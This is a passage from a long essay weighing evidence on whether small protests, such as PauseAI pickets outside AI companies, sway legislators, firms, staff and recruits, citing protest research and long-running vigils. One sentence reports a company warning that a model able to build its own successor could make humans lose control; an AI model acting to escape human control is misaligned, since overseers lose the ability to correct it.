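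The two views are closer than they look, since neither gives much hope to protesters whose demand most people reject. In an invented example, a bill has a 5 percent chance of passing when most voters oppose it and a 20 percent chance when most support it. Burstein would expect a wave of protest to leave both chances about the same unless it changed what voters thought or how much they cared. Agnone would expect protest to make little difference when most voters oppose the bill, but to raise its chance to, say, 30 percent when most support it.

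The remaining disagreement is hard to settle with statistics. If protest changes public opinion, holding opinion constant hides part of protest's effect, and the estimate will be too low. But polls were infrequent for much of the period these studies cover, and they often recorded which side people were on but not how strongly they felt. The estimate may then be too high, because it includes the effect of strong feelings that would have moved legislators anyway.

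Burstein seems more likely to be right about protest's effect on laws, and his critics about its effect on legislators' attention. King and his colleagues found that protest led to more hearings even after accounting for public opinion. Legislators can hold a hearing without defying their voters, but passing a law that most voters oppose is much harder. What AI protesters demand therefore matters, because a picket for compulsory safety tests would probably have more public support to amplify than a picket for a pause.

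### Whether the findings cover a few dozen people

None of these studies separately estimates the effect of a 30-person picket, and some are more likely than others to include pickets that small.

| Study | Place and period | What protest changed | What did the work | Are tiny protests in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, Bentele and Soule | US, 1960–1986 | More hearings on rights issues | Frequency, relative to other issues | Only if newspapers reported them |
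| Walgrave and Vliegenthart | Belgium, 1993–2000 | Slightly more cabinet decisions and laws, and questions on some issues | Frequency for decisions and questions, size for laws | Some small marches, but no standing pickets |
| Barrie and colleagues | UK, 2017–2019 | One extra tweet per five protests, no extra speeches | Whether a local protest took place | Probably many, but sizes unknown |
| McAdam and Su | US, 1965–1973 | More votes on the war, or more votes for peace | Size for the pace, violence for the direction | Only if the New York Times reported them |
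| Gillion | US, 1960s–1990s | Small effect on legislators | Several marks, including more than 100 people | Some, with less weight |

The Washington police records show that newspapers leave out most small protests. The few they cover are unusual because something about them interested a reporter, so an average based on newspaper data would make the typical picket look more influential than it is.

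The Belgian researchers partly avoided this by using police archives, which recorded two-thirds of the marches in their data, including half of the total that appeared in no other source. But they counted a protest only if people walked from one place to another, so their data would leave out 30 people standing outside a ministry all afternoon, no matter how many reporters came.

Barrie and colleagues come closest to covering small protests. They took their events from a map on the movement's website, where local organisers could list a protest of any size. Some of those school strikes probably had a dozen pupils, and others had thousands of people. If only the big ones affected MPs, the average effect would still be positive, so the study can't show that the small ones led any MP to tweet.

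### At Westminster or the US Capitol

A picket at parliament also tells an MP less about her own voters than a protest in her constituency does. She could see from the climate strikes that people in her area cared enough to protest. Thirty people outside Westminster may come from 30 constituencies, and she can't tell whether any of them could vote for her. Even if all 30 lived in her constituency, they would be about 0.04 percent of its voters. A member of the US House of Representatives has roughly 760,000 constituents, so the same group would be about 0.004 percent of them. But American parties control their members' votes less tightly, so a member who is persuaded may be freer to act.

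A legislator can still learn from the picket that an issue exists and what some people want done about it. That may have been useful in 2023, because many politicians had never heard anyone argue seriously for halting AI development. It is less useful now that the companies themselves warn of the danger. She most needs to know how many of her voters care, and a picket of 30 strangers is poor evidence of that.

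Other methods would give her better evidence. The British parliament considers petitions with more than 100,000 signatures for debate, and its website shows how many people in each constituency have signed. Thirty volunteers could also each ask to meet their own MP, who would then know that at least one voter cares. The American environmental research suggests that protest has more effect alongside this kind of lobbying, so a picket may be most useful on a day when some of the protesters have meetings inside the building.

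Backbenchers can also raise subjects that neither party leadership has taken up, for example in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, where MPs debated AI in December 2025. A speech there does not commit anyone to a law, and a picket outside is one of many things that might prompt an MP to speak.

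## What a picket does to the company it targets

A company can change its plans without a parliamentary majority or a new law, so a picket outside its office might get results faster than one outside a parliament. But a company has no voters, so protesters have to influence it through the people it depends on, mainly investors, customers, regulators and staff.

### Protests and share prices

Brayden King and Sarah Soule measured how share prices moved when people protested against American companies, using 342 protests that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. The most common subjects were labour conditions, nuclear safety and discrimination against African Americans.

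Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to protest, so King and Soule had to estimate what each price would have done anyway:

1. They measured how closely the company's shares had followed the whole market over a 239-day period before the protest.
2. They used this to predict the shares' return on each of 26 days, from 20 days before the protest to five days after. They started early because groups often announce protests in advance, and investors may react to the announcement.
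3. They subtracted the predicted return from the real one and added up the differences.

Suppose a company's shares normally rise and fall in step with the market. If the market gains 2 percent over the 26 days and the shares gain 1 percent, the shares have done 1 point worse than predicted. King and Soule found an average shortfall of almost exactly 1 point, and smaller ones over shorter periods. They then repeated the test, leaving out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a takeover, a lawsuit or layoffs.

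| Period around the protest | All 342 protests | 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 11 days | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| 2 days | −0.27% | −0.30% |

The 26-day figure fell by more than half between the columns, though King and Soule described the drop as slight. A second way of averaging gave larger shortfalls, 1.53 percent before and 0.96 percent after. The results in the second column are also of borderline statistical significance, since chance alone would produce each of them about one time in 20.

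The long period may also include losses that began before the protest. If a factory has an accident, its owner's shares may fall at once and protesters may arrive a fortnight later, and the method would then attribute the fall to the protest. This is less likely to distort the two-day figure, which hardly changed when King and Soule removed other company news. A fall of about 0.3 percent is therefore the safest estimate.

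#### Crowd size, issue and coverage

King and Soule found that a protest's size made no statistically significant difference to the damage it did, though they had expected bigger protests to do more. Neither the number of organisations involved nor the presence of a boycott made a significant difference either. The average protest in their data had about 90 people, but a few big ones must have pulled that average up, so most were small by the definition used here. That makes the study more relevant to a picket of 30 than most research on protest.

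But the New York Times had reported all of these protests, and a picket that no newspaper mentions might have no effect on investors. Each extra paragraph of coverage was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, and the typical report had eight paragraphs. King told BYU News that the best weapon of the "little guy" is "the media giving the story a lot of space". He may be right, but editors also give more space to worse scandals, which would hurt a company's shares even if nobody protested.

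The issue mattered more than the size of the crowd. Compared with protests about other issues, returns were roughly 4 points lower when protests concerned workers and 5.5 points lower when they concerned consumers. Investors presumably know that unhappy workers and customers cost a company money, whereas the risk of human extinction doesn't affect next year's revenue. Returns were also almost 4 points lower when protests lasted several days. That might encourage hunger strikers, but only about one protest in eleven lasted that long.

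Companies that had already received heavy press coverage suffered less, probably because investors had already heard the criticism. AI companies are among the most heavily covered in the world, and Anthropic had described the danger in its prospectus.

Someone could easily misuse these findings to blame protesters for the fall in Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading. According to International Business Times UK, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13 percent, on a day when people were protesting outside the headquarters and at the Nasdaq exchange in New York. But King and Soule's method couldn't have used that day, because the shares had no trading history from which to predict their return and a stock market debut is major company news in itself. The company was worth about $1.7 trillion, so even a 0.3 percent fall would be about $5 billion. If thirty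 people with signs could reliably cause a fall that size, speculators would fund pickets.

King and Soule also didn't examine whether the companies changed their behaviour afterwards. A fall in the share price gives executives a reason to listen, but they may decide that meeting the protesters' demand would cost shareholders more than the protest does.

### Why Wal-Mart withdrew

*Trouble in Store* (Ingram, Yue and Rao, 2010) examines protests against Wal-Mart, an American retailer that did change its plans. Between 1998 and 2005, Wal-Mart proposed 1,599 new stores and met protests over 563 of them. It failed to open 65 percent of the stores that drew protests, compared with about 19 percent of the rest. After allowing for differences between towns, the paper estimates that a protest cut a store's chance of opening by 64 percent.

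Ingram and colleagues explain why Wal-Mart, the world's largest retailer, so often gave way to a few residents. A proposal cost about $150,000, mostly for studies of things like noise and traffic, while a store could cost more than $10 million. Wal-Mart also couldn't tell beforehand which towns would object. Even the researchers' statistical model, which included each town's politics and population, identified only 192 of the 563 protests. So the company put forward many proposals and waited to see which ones met opposition.

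When residents organised against a proposed store, Wal-Mart learned that they might delay it through planning hearings and lawsuits, and that fewer people might shop there. It could then drop the proposal cheaply and try another town. A long public fight would have been worse, because it could have united scattered local groups against the company.

A protest didn't need to be big to show Wal-Mart that a town could organise and might do more. The researchers didn't record how many people took part. They counted petitions, demands for public hearings, lobbying for limits on store size, and lawsuits, and found that no form worked better than the others. They suggest that any of these was enough to show Wal-Mart what a town could do. Protests led by an organisation, such as a residents' group or a church, were more effective, which fits that explanation.

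The estimate of 64 percent may be too high. Residents are more likely to fight a store when they think they can win, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences between towns that they had measured. Their records may also be incomplete. They had a full list of the stores that opened, but had to find the abandoned proposals through press reports and campaigners' websites, chiefly the database of an anti-Wal-Mart group. These sources could easily have missed unopposed stores that Wal-Mart quietly dropped, which would make unopposed stores look more likely to open than they were and so overstate the effect of protest. Still, it would take a lot of missing proposals to close the gap between 65 percent and 19 percent.

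### What carries over to an AI company

Wal-Mart could fully satisfy protesters by dropping a proposed store, then build ten miles away. An AI company can't do the same for PauseAI, which objects to frontier development wherever it happens. Stopping would also mean giving up the company's main business, whereas Wal-Mart gave up one store among thousands. Wal-Mart was more likely to persist with a protested store when it expected higher profits there, so an AI company can be expected to fight hard for its best models.

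An AI company also learns less from a picket than Wal-Mart learned from a town's protest. Residents could ask planning boards and courts to block a store, but no planning board decides whether Anthropic may train a model. Staff at AI companies already know the arguments about extinction, and often know the protesters.

A picket at an AI lab does not drive away customers, because nobody has to pass a protester to use a chatbot. By contrast, when civil rights protesters sat in at segregated businesses in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960, regular customers stayed away. A Woolworth's manager put the store's loss at $200,000 and said that its profits had halved. The city's store managers eventually agreed to integrate.

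Under these conditions, ignoring a picket is usually the company's easiest response. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the 2025 hunger strikes, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

The Wal-Mart reasoning fits data centres much better. A data centre needs land and usually local permission, and the company can often build it in another county. A dozen residents at a planning meeting could therefore give the company the kind of warning Wal-Mart looked for. They might stop construction there, but the company would probably train the same model somewhere else.

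Companies may also make small concessions without changing their plans. When Wal-Mart opened a store despite a protest, it gave on average $1,886 more to local causes than it otherwise would have. An AI company might similarly offer the organisers a friendly meeting. That may not be progress, because the company may offer the meeting to avoid doing anything else.

### The staff who walk past

Researchers are probably the people an AI company most needs to avoid upsetting. They are hard to replace, they can leave for a competitor, and some share the protesters' fears. Michaël Trazzi has said that protesters want to be where the employees are. Guido Reichstadter addressed his 2025 appeal to Anthropic's "management, directors, and employees" (The San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI*, 2025). One supporter thought Anthropic was a better place for his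 hunger strike than OpenAI because many Anthropic employees care about safety, so the strike would start more arguments inside the company.

A critic replied that the strike would mostly reach people who already agreed with it. That would seriously weaken a campaign to win over the public, but it matters less here because an employee who is privately uneasy might only need a push. Ingram and colleagues think protests had this effect in Wal-Mart towns, where residents who had kept quiet learned from them that their neighbours objected too. The comparison is imperfect because an employee learns nothing about her colleagues' views from a picket of outsiders. She would learn more from seeing a colleague stop to talk to the picketers.

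Many employees may never see the picket. Anthropic requires its staff to be in the office only about 25 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. If they come in only as often as required and spread their days evenly, a picket on one weekday can reach only about a quarter of them. A Saturday protest, such as PauseAI UK's march past the London offices in February 2026, will reach hardly any. A month-long fast should reach far more, since nearly everyone who uses the building would pass it at least once.

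Employees who do pass the protesters may not want to stop. TechRadar also reports that workers at Anthropic and OpenAI have recently faced threats, and that Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay home for two days because its security guards might strike. Employees worried about their safety have a reason to hurry past strangers at the door. The protesters' language may also put them off. When Reichstadter ended his fast, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race, and few employees will recognise themselves in that, even if they have doubts about their work.

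Two hunger strikers report sympathy from employees of the companies they targeted. Trazzi says that DeepMind employees supported his strike. Elliot Callender says that several Anthropic employees he spoke to during his were sympathetic, as were people he believed were connected to the investment firm a16z. Callender's claim comes from InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) ("Activist on third day of hunger strike at Anthropic, demanding a warning about AI risks"), a Ukrainian article that relays another outlet's report. The article also says that he wanted to avoid fasting for more than 40 days to spare Anthropic bad publicity, although he had told reporters that bad press was how a long fast would put pressure on the company. It therefore isn't a reliable source for what he said, let alone for what the employees thought. People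 are also likely to be kind to someone who hasn't eaten for three days, even if they disagree with his demands.

David Krueger, of the AI-risk awareness group Evitable, doubts that demonstrations have much influence on Anthropic's employees. He told reporters at the November protest that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", meaning that they accepted the company's approach uncritically. Krueger wants the public to take AI risk seriously, so he has no obvious reason to play down the protests. But he was giving his impression of only some employees. A picket that left most of the staff unmoved could still matter if it prompted two or three senior researchers to object.

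#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", over five times the number of people who marched past three of the companies' San Francisco offices that month. Protesters had been standing outside AI companies' offices for three years by then and may deserve some of the credit for the letter.

No signatory or former employee appears to have said publicly that a street protest influenced them, so the link is unproven. The signatories also had more direct reasons for concern than a protest, because they work on the systems. According to TechSpot, Anthropic had said in June that its model Claude could already run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, and that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

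Protest may still have helped in ways nobody would think to mention, for example by making it feel less strange to say such things aloud. An anonymous survey could test this cheaply by asking signatories whether they had ever seen or spoken to protesters and what made them sign. People are poor judges of what influenced them, but if hardly any signatories had noticed a protest, the pickets could not have done much directly.

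The clearest examples so far are of former employees joining protests, rather than of protests affecting companies. Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo had already left Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, when they spoke at the November rally.

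## How protesting changes the protesters and draws in others

Coxon and Kokotajlo had firm views about AI before they spoke at a protest, but other people may protest first and become committed later. If so, a picket that nobody in the building notices can still achieve something, because a few of the people who came for an afternoon may go on to organise the next one.

### The volunteers who went to Mississippi and those who stayed at home

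In the summer of 1964, about a thousand volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, went to Mississippi to help Black people register to vote and to teach in summer schools. The project became known as Freedom Summer. Opponents killed four participants and beat 80, and police made about a thousand arrests.

The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the application forms in an archive in Atlanta, according to Contretemps' *Compte-rendu : "Freedom Summer. Luttes pour les droits civiques", de Doug McAdam*, a French review of his book. He found 720 from people who went and 239 from "no-shows", his term for people who withdrew before the summer. In the 1980s he sent questionnaires to those he could trace and interviewed 40 from each group.

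The no-shows make an unusually good control group because they and the participants had all volunteered for the same risky summer project, and their application forms recorded what they were like beforehand. Activists normally differ from other people long before their first protest, so later differences are weak evidence that protesting changed them. McAdam's two groups had similar politics, and nearly half of all applicants were already active in civil rights. The one significant difference, according to the blog review *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties* (2008), was that the no-shows knew fewer other people and groups involved in the project.

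Twenty years later, 70 percent of the volunteers belonged to a political organisation, compared with 50 percent of the no-shows. Going to Mississippi still predicted later activism when McAdam controlled for other differences, and so did the number of fellow volunteers someone was still in touch with in 1970. Many volunteers had also suffered for their politics. Only half were married, compared with 72 percent of the no-shows, and they earned less and were twice as likely to be unemployed.

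The no-shows are an imperfect control group because they had fewer activist friends from the start, and having such friends makes people more likely to stay active. They also didn't withdraw at random. Someone who lost their nerve in June 1964 might have avoided later protests whatever happened in Mississippi. The follow-up also missed many people. A summary on a course blog, *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), gives 212 volunteers and 118 no-shows, about 29 percent of the volunteers' forms and 49 percent of the no-shows' forms. Volunteers who had left politics may have been harder to find or less keen to answer, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

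McAdam himself emphasised friendship. In a passage from the book quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, he says the volunteers had not been appreciably more committed than the no-shows, but their ties to the project left them better placed to act. Those still active in the 1980s had kept up their links with organisations and other activists. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006), a study of an American campaign in solidarity with Nicaragua in the 1980s, also found that personal ties mattered.

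A summer of volunteering in Mississippi is a much bigger commitment than a three-hour picket. McAdam later studied Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas, and again compared people who had done the work with people who could have done it but didn't. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America* reports that those who completed the programme were less involved in activist organisations, and that those who had never taken up their places were the most involved in service afterwards. McAdam believes that the great majority of volunteering has little lasting effect, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Civic Impact of Youth Volunteerism*.

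The hunger strikes are the AI protests closest to Freedom Summer in intensity. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside DeepMind in September 2025 and was leading marches in San Francisco six months later, which fits McAdam's finding that Freedom Summer volunteers became more active afterward than applicants who withdrew. But Trazzi had already worked on AI safety for years, and there is nobody who signed up to fast and then withdrew to compare him with.

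### Students who were paid to count a crowd

Chance did decide who protested in an experiment in Hong Kong. Every year on 1 July, people there marched for democratic rights. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, wanted to know whether going once makes someone more likely to go again. They recruited students at one university and followed 849 of them through these steps:

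1. In June 2017 they picked about 45 percent of the students at random and offered each HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of that year's march. The task took five minutes, but a student had to be at the march to do it.
2. They offered another group similar money to help measure crowding in metro stations a week later, to check that payment alone didn't change anyone's politics. It didn't seem to.
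3. They sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and varied how many in each group got the offer to count marchers. In some groups it was at most one student, in some half, and in others three-quarters.
4. In July 2018, when nobody was paying, they asked who had marched again.

About 1 percent of the students who weren't offered money marched in 2017. The offer raised attendance by about 11 percentage points that year and 5 points the next. For every 100 people the money brought to the first march, about 47 extra people came to the second. The Tea Party study also found that protest led to more protest, but because it compared counties, it doesn't show whether the same people came back.

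The average hides a large difference between the groups:

| Share of the student's group that got the offer | Effect on marching in 2017 | Effect on marching in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One student at most | +13 points | −3 points |
| Half | +11 points | +3 points |
| Three-quarters | +11 points | +8 points |

In 2017 the money worked about equally well in all the groups. A year later, the effect persisted only among students whose classmates had also been offered money. The small negative effect on students who were alone in getting the offer may be due to chance.

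Bursztyn and his co-authors think the reason is that students made friends by marching together. Students who got the offer in the half and three-quarters groups reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people. Their classmates without the offer were no more likely to march in 2018, so knowing people who had gone wasn't enough. Political opinions explained little. Among students who had planned to march in 2018, those with the offer in the three-quarters groups were by far the most likely to go, and more than 40 percent did. Friends can arrange to meet at a march, and it's awkward to let them down.

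These results rest on small numbers. About 380 students got the offer, which brought roughly 40 extra people to the first march and 19 to the second, and the study relied on the students' own reports. But because the students were selected at random, it avoids a doubt about the Freedom Summer study, that people who took part may already have differed from those who didn't. Both studies suggest that friends help keep people involved.

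A newcomer to a picket of 20 can meet everyone there in an afternoon, which might give small pickets an advantage over large marches. A student who went alone to the Hong Kong march of about 50,000 could easily have spoken to nobody. PauseAI offered drinks after its protests in October 2023, and on this evidence the drinks may have done more than the signs to bring people to the next protest.

### Joining before agreeing

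The sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 American anti-abortion activists to find out how they had joined the movement. According to Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010), only 13 percent were "self starters", people whose convictions led them to contact an organisation, and about half had been ambivalent or in favour of abortion rights before they took part. Climate Advocacy Lab, a resource site for campaigners, gives a slightly lower total, with 23 percent in favour of abortion rights at their first event and 20 percent undecided. Munson thought that relationships and the feeling of belonging to something larger had then shaped their beliefs. He found that action often comes before belief, according to Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*.

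Munson's accounts of activists who were undecided at first are good news for anyone who wants to bring a doubtful friend to a picket. They are weaker evidence that pickets convert people, because he spoke to the activists who had stayed. If 100 undecided people came to one anti-abortion event and 95 never returned, the other five would still tell him that they had been undecided at first. People may also misremember what they used to think.

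Most AI protests seem to recruit in the opposite order, starting with people who already believe the argument. PauseAI UK says it isn't especially well placed to make more of the public worry about AI, and sees its job as getting people who already worry to act. It may be missing some of the people Munson describes, who would come because a friend asked them.

Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac (2016), in *The biographical consequences of protest and activism*, reviewed 57 papers on how protest changes the people who take part. They sorted the reported changes into 19 kinds, including changes in self-confidence, organising skills, divorce and diet. Some of the changes were large. For example, during a campaign against a road in east London, some residents who had started by defending a local green went on to join anti-capitalist protests.

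Only six of the 57 papers contained any measurements from before people took part, so it is hard to tell whether protesting caused the changes they describe. Former activists are more likely to have creative jobs, for example, but creative people may be more likely to protest. Vestergren and colleagues are fairly certain that attending one protest won't transform anybody's life, though they think it might improve well-being a little. One participant in the San Francisco protest of October 2023 found it more tiring than an average hour of work. Another called it a very important experience and would, in hindsight, have paid quite a bit of money to go.

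### When two people are enough to start something

The sociologist Mark Granovetter asked how the presence of some people brings in others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot. He called people with a threshold of zero, who will act even if nobody else does, "instigators".

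Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still start, but everybody else would be waiting for at least two people, so the protest would end with one person in it. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a pollster would find the two crowds almost identical. A tiny turnout is therefore poor evidence of how many people would join a bigger protest.

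The first PauseAI UK protest, when Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller stood outside DeepMind, could have drawn in others only if somebody was prepared to be the third person and heard about it. If the next most willing Londoner needed to see 20 others protesting before joining, the two could have stood there every month without drawing anyone else. A protest that nobody hears about also draws no one, however low people's thresholds are. The rioters in Granovetter's threshold model can all see one another, but two people on a pavement depend on a photograph or a friend to spread the word.

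That protest may have mattered in a simpler way, because Miller, who took part, now runs the group. But someone willing to protest with only one other person would quite possibly have found his way into the movement anyway.

An organiser whose protest is too small for the next person to join can ask 20 people to promise to come if 19 others do, so that nobody has to go first. Bringing in people from elsewhere also works. Volunteers in London for PauseAI's training conference in June 2025 probably added to the numbers at its DeepMind protest. That may have shown Londoners who would never join a group of 20 that a larger protest was possible.

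Whether small protests cause later growth depends on what leads people to join. PauseAI UK describes the public as a bell curve in which each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming concerned about AI, and it expects progress in AI to be the main reason the group grows. In that case, attendance could keep rising even if the early pickets had attracted nobody, although the group would still need organisers ready to receive the newcomers. Early pickets matter much more in Granovetter's threshold model, where people join in response to how many others have already joined. Attendance figures alone can't show which account is right, because both predict growth.

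Granovetter's assumption that a crowd attracts people may not hold when the crowd is made up of strangers. In an earlier experiment at the same Hong Kong university, some of the same researchers found that expecting a bigger turnout made students less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. They reconcile this with the later result by arguing that people feel freer to stay home when strangers attend, but find going easier and more enjoyable when friends do. If that is right, telling the public that protests keep doubling may recruit fewer people than getting each regular to bring a friend.

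### What it costs the protesters

Activists sometimes burn out, becoming emotionally exhausted by the demands of their cause. One of the studies that Vestergren and colleagues reviewed found that 38 percent of participants put more into activism than they got out of it, and that this led to burnout. The risk is probably greatest in groups with few organisers. Miller largely ran PauseAI UK alone until 2025, and attendance fell when he was busy.

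Defeat discourages people too. In another study in the review, 18 of 37 experienced activists described feelings such as disappointment, fear or loss of motivation. The review has little on poor turnout specifically, but standing with 12 people after expecting 50 may feel similar. Animal rights activists who kept losing campaigns avoided giving up by focusing on what they thought they had achieved, such as making more people aware of the issue. That keeps a group going, but it could also stop its members from noticing that a tactic doesn't work.

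The friendships that bring regulars back can also make a group hard to join, since newcomers may feel like outsiders. One attendee at the San Francisco protest, who already knew about 80 percent of the people there, thought PauseAI hadn't yet set off an independent protest movement.

One critic of the October 2023 protests thought that public protest locks a movement into its positions and encourages people to think in terms of us and them. This would make it harder to admit a mistake, such as if slowing AI turned out to be the wrong policy. Some of the studies in the review find that protesters come to distrust the authorities more, though the clearest cases involved clashes with police. An orderly picket with a permit seems unlikely to increase distrust much, but an arrest might.

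### What the AI groups know about their own recruits

PauseAI UK says, without giving a number, that a large fraction of its members had never done grassroots campaigning before. It regards this as a strength because it makes the group more appealing to people who aren't very political. A first protest can also put someone off. The one first-time protester who described the February 2026 march in detail doubted that he would come to another joint march.

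The group's most deliberate attempt to turn supporters into organisers is its training conference, PauseCon. At the first, in London in June 2025, volunteers learned to organise and to explain their case. PauseAI UK credits it with leading PauseAI Germany to organise a petition that 150 German professors signed, and with inspiring a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to start and fund a second PauseCon in Brussels in February 2026. The Brussels event included two days of workshops and a public conference in the European Parliament, and several participants later met their own members of the parliament.

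Those are more concrete results than most pickets can show, and a petition by professors probably impresses politicians more than a protest of the same size would. But PauseAI UK chose the examples, volunteers who travel to another country for a training weekend are already committed, and the German group might have organised its petition anyway. People do attend PauseCon together and make friends in the movement, which the Hong Kong result suggests is what makes people more active. If a future conference had more applicants than places, the organisers could test this by allocating places by lottery and comparing how active the accepted and rejected applicants were a year later.

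No AI protest group appears to publish retention figures, meaning the share of people at one protest who come to another. Miller's estimate that about 100 people turn up fairly reliably doesn't show how many others came once and did not return, but it gives a rough idea of how much of a crowd is made up of regulars. If PauseAI brought 150 of the February marchers and all its regulars came, they made up as much as two-thirds of its contingent.

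The Hong Kong surveys may be a rough guide to how often protesters ordinarily return. Without any payment, between 24 and 43 percent of the students who marched one year marched again the next. At that rate, a picket of 30 with five newcomers would gain one or two people who still came a year later, and each would take 45 to 90 volunteer hours to gain. That would be a good result for a group with a core of about 20 people, but a picket that drew only the same 30 regulars would gain no one.

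## Vigils kept for years by one person or a few

A protest that the same few people keep up for years looks like a poor way to bring in newcomers who come back. Some people have kept one up anyway, in a few cases until they died. Because these protests lasted so long, we can follow what came of them much further than we can for a three-hour picket.

### The White House Peace Vigil

William Thomas began a vigil for nuclear disarmament outside the White House on 3 June 1981, with a sign that read "Wanted: Wisdom and Honesty". Concepción Picciotto, an immigrant from Spain, joined him that August, and Ellen Benjamin, who later married Thomas, joined in 1984. With a changing group of volunteers, they kept somebody in Lafayette Park, across the street from the White House, almost around the clock. Thomas died in 2009 and Picciotto in 2016, and Philipos Melaku-Bello then led the vigil.

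At first Congress took almost no notice. *D.C. BALLOT BECOMES GROUND ZERO FOR DISARMAMENT* (Sanchez, 1993) reports that the Thomases visited every member once a year for three years to ask for a constitutional amendment on disarmament. Ellen Thomas counted at least 1,500 visits and three responses, all saying that members needed to hear it from their constituents first.

So the couple went to the constituents. The District of Columbia lets residents put a proposal on the ballot if enough voters sign a petition. The Thomases and a small group of volunteers spent months collecting the 16,000 signatures required. Their proposal, Initiative 37, required the mayor to ask Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District's delegate in Congress, to introduce an amendment abolishing nuclear weapons. It passed on 14 September 1993 with 56 percent of the vote, 41,702 to 32,422, according to the D.C. Council's *Nuclear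 Disarmament and Economic Conversion Constitutional Amendment Proposal Act of 1992* (1994).

Luck helped the campaigners, because the death of the council's chairman, John Wilson, forced a special election and the initiative came to a vote a year early. In a note published with an old letter from him (Wilson 1992), they say that the initiative got little publicity and that politicians noticed it with little time left to campaign against it.

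Norton had opposed the measure and said she would ignore the result, according to Clardy (1993), in *Anti-nuke initiative OK'd by D.C. voters*. She thought disarmament should be pursued through legislation, not the Constitution. Four months later she introduced a bill, the U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Disarmament and Economic Conversion Act* (1994), which names Initiative 37 in its title. It would have required the United States to dismantle its nuclear weapons once every other nuclear-armed country was legally bound to do the same.

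Norton has introduced a version in every Congress since, the seventeenth in March 2025, and she still credits the 1993 vote. The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Weapons Abolition and Conversion Act of 2025* (2025) went to the same two House committees as the original. In a letter reproduced in Ellen Thomas's *End Nuclear Weapons*, supporters say no version has got out of committee or reached the Senate. She is retiring at the end of her current term, according to WTOP's *DC Del. Eleanor Holmes Norton plans to retire* (2026), so the bill will need a new sponsor in 2027.

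The link between the vigil and the bill is unusually well documented. Sanchez calls the Thomases almost solely responsible for getting the question on the ballot, and the bill's title refers to the result. But Norton changed her mind after 41,702 people had voted, and the couple got the question on the ballot with a petition. The vigil had brought them together and given them a base, but by then it had taken about 100,000 hours to keep one person in the park, while collecting the signatures took a few months.

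#### How it ended

The authorities cleared the peace vigil outside the White House in two stages in September 2025. On 5 September a correspondent for a conservative network complained to President Trump about the vigil's tent. Trump said he hadn't known about it and told his staff to take it down that day (Associated Press, *A decades-long peace vigil outside the White House is dismantled*, 2025). Park Police removed the tent early on Sunday 7 September, and volunteers carried on with their signs. Officers cleared what was left on Thursday 18 September (Deseret News, *Trump orders removal of peace vigil protest in front of White House*, 2025).

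The National Park Service said the site was "out of compliance" with its regulations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Peace vigil outside White House*. The American Civil Liberties Union of D.C. (ACLU of D.C., 2026) says the vigil lost its permit summarily and that police gave no notice. The government closed Lafayette Park for repairs in early 2026, and a fence still surrounded it at the end of August, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *No Permanent Fence Around Lafayette Park* (2026).

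Trump had been president for more than four and a half years in total when he said he hadn't heard of the vigil. If that was true, he had not noticed a 44-year protest outside his own home. Other presidents did notice it. Zangas (2026) reports in *Evicted Peace Vigil Activists Stake Claim To Lost First Amendment Rights*, a sympathetic account, that several sent food out at Thanksgiving and that one of Barack Obama's daughters came over to talk. These kindnesses aren't evidence that the vigil changed nuclear policy.

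### Brian Haw in Parliament Square

Brian Haw, a carpenter and evangelical Christian, began camping opposite the British Parliament on 2 June 2001 to protest against economic sanctions on Iraq. He later protested against the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as well. He rarely left the square and lived on food that supporters brought him. A few people joined him, including Barbara Tucker from December 2005. He went to Germany for cancer treatment in January 2011 and died there that June.

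British policy on the wars didn't change in the way Haw wanted. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and still had troops fighting in Afghanistan when he died. This is weak evidence against one-man protests in particular, since the enormous London march of February 2003 didn't stop the invasion either. Haw stood for Parliament in 2005 in the constituency that includes the square and got 298 votes, or 0.8 percent.

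He did influence the law on protest. MPs with offices nearby objected to his megaphone, and in 2003 a House of Commons committee held a short inquiry. It heard that terrorists could hide explosives in a permanent protest, and recommended changing the law. The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 then banned demonstrations around Parliament that the police had not authorised. Haw and the authorities spent the next two years arguing about whether and how it applied to him:

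- In July 2005 he won a court ruling that the act did not cover his protest, because he had started it before the act existed.
- In May 2006 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It said Parliament had clearly meant to include protests that were already under way.
- Later that month 78 police officers removed all but one of his placards, because he had refused to keep his display within three metres. The operation cost £27,000.
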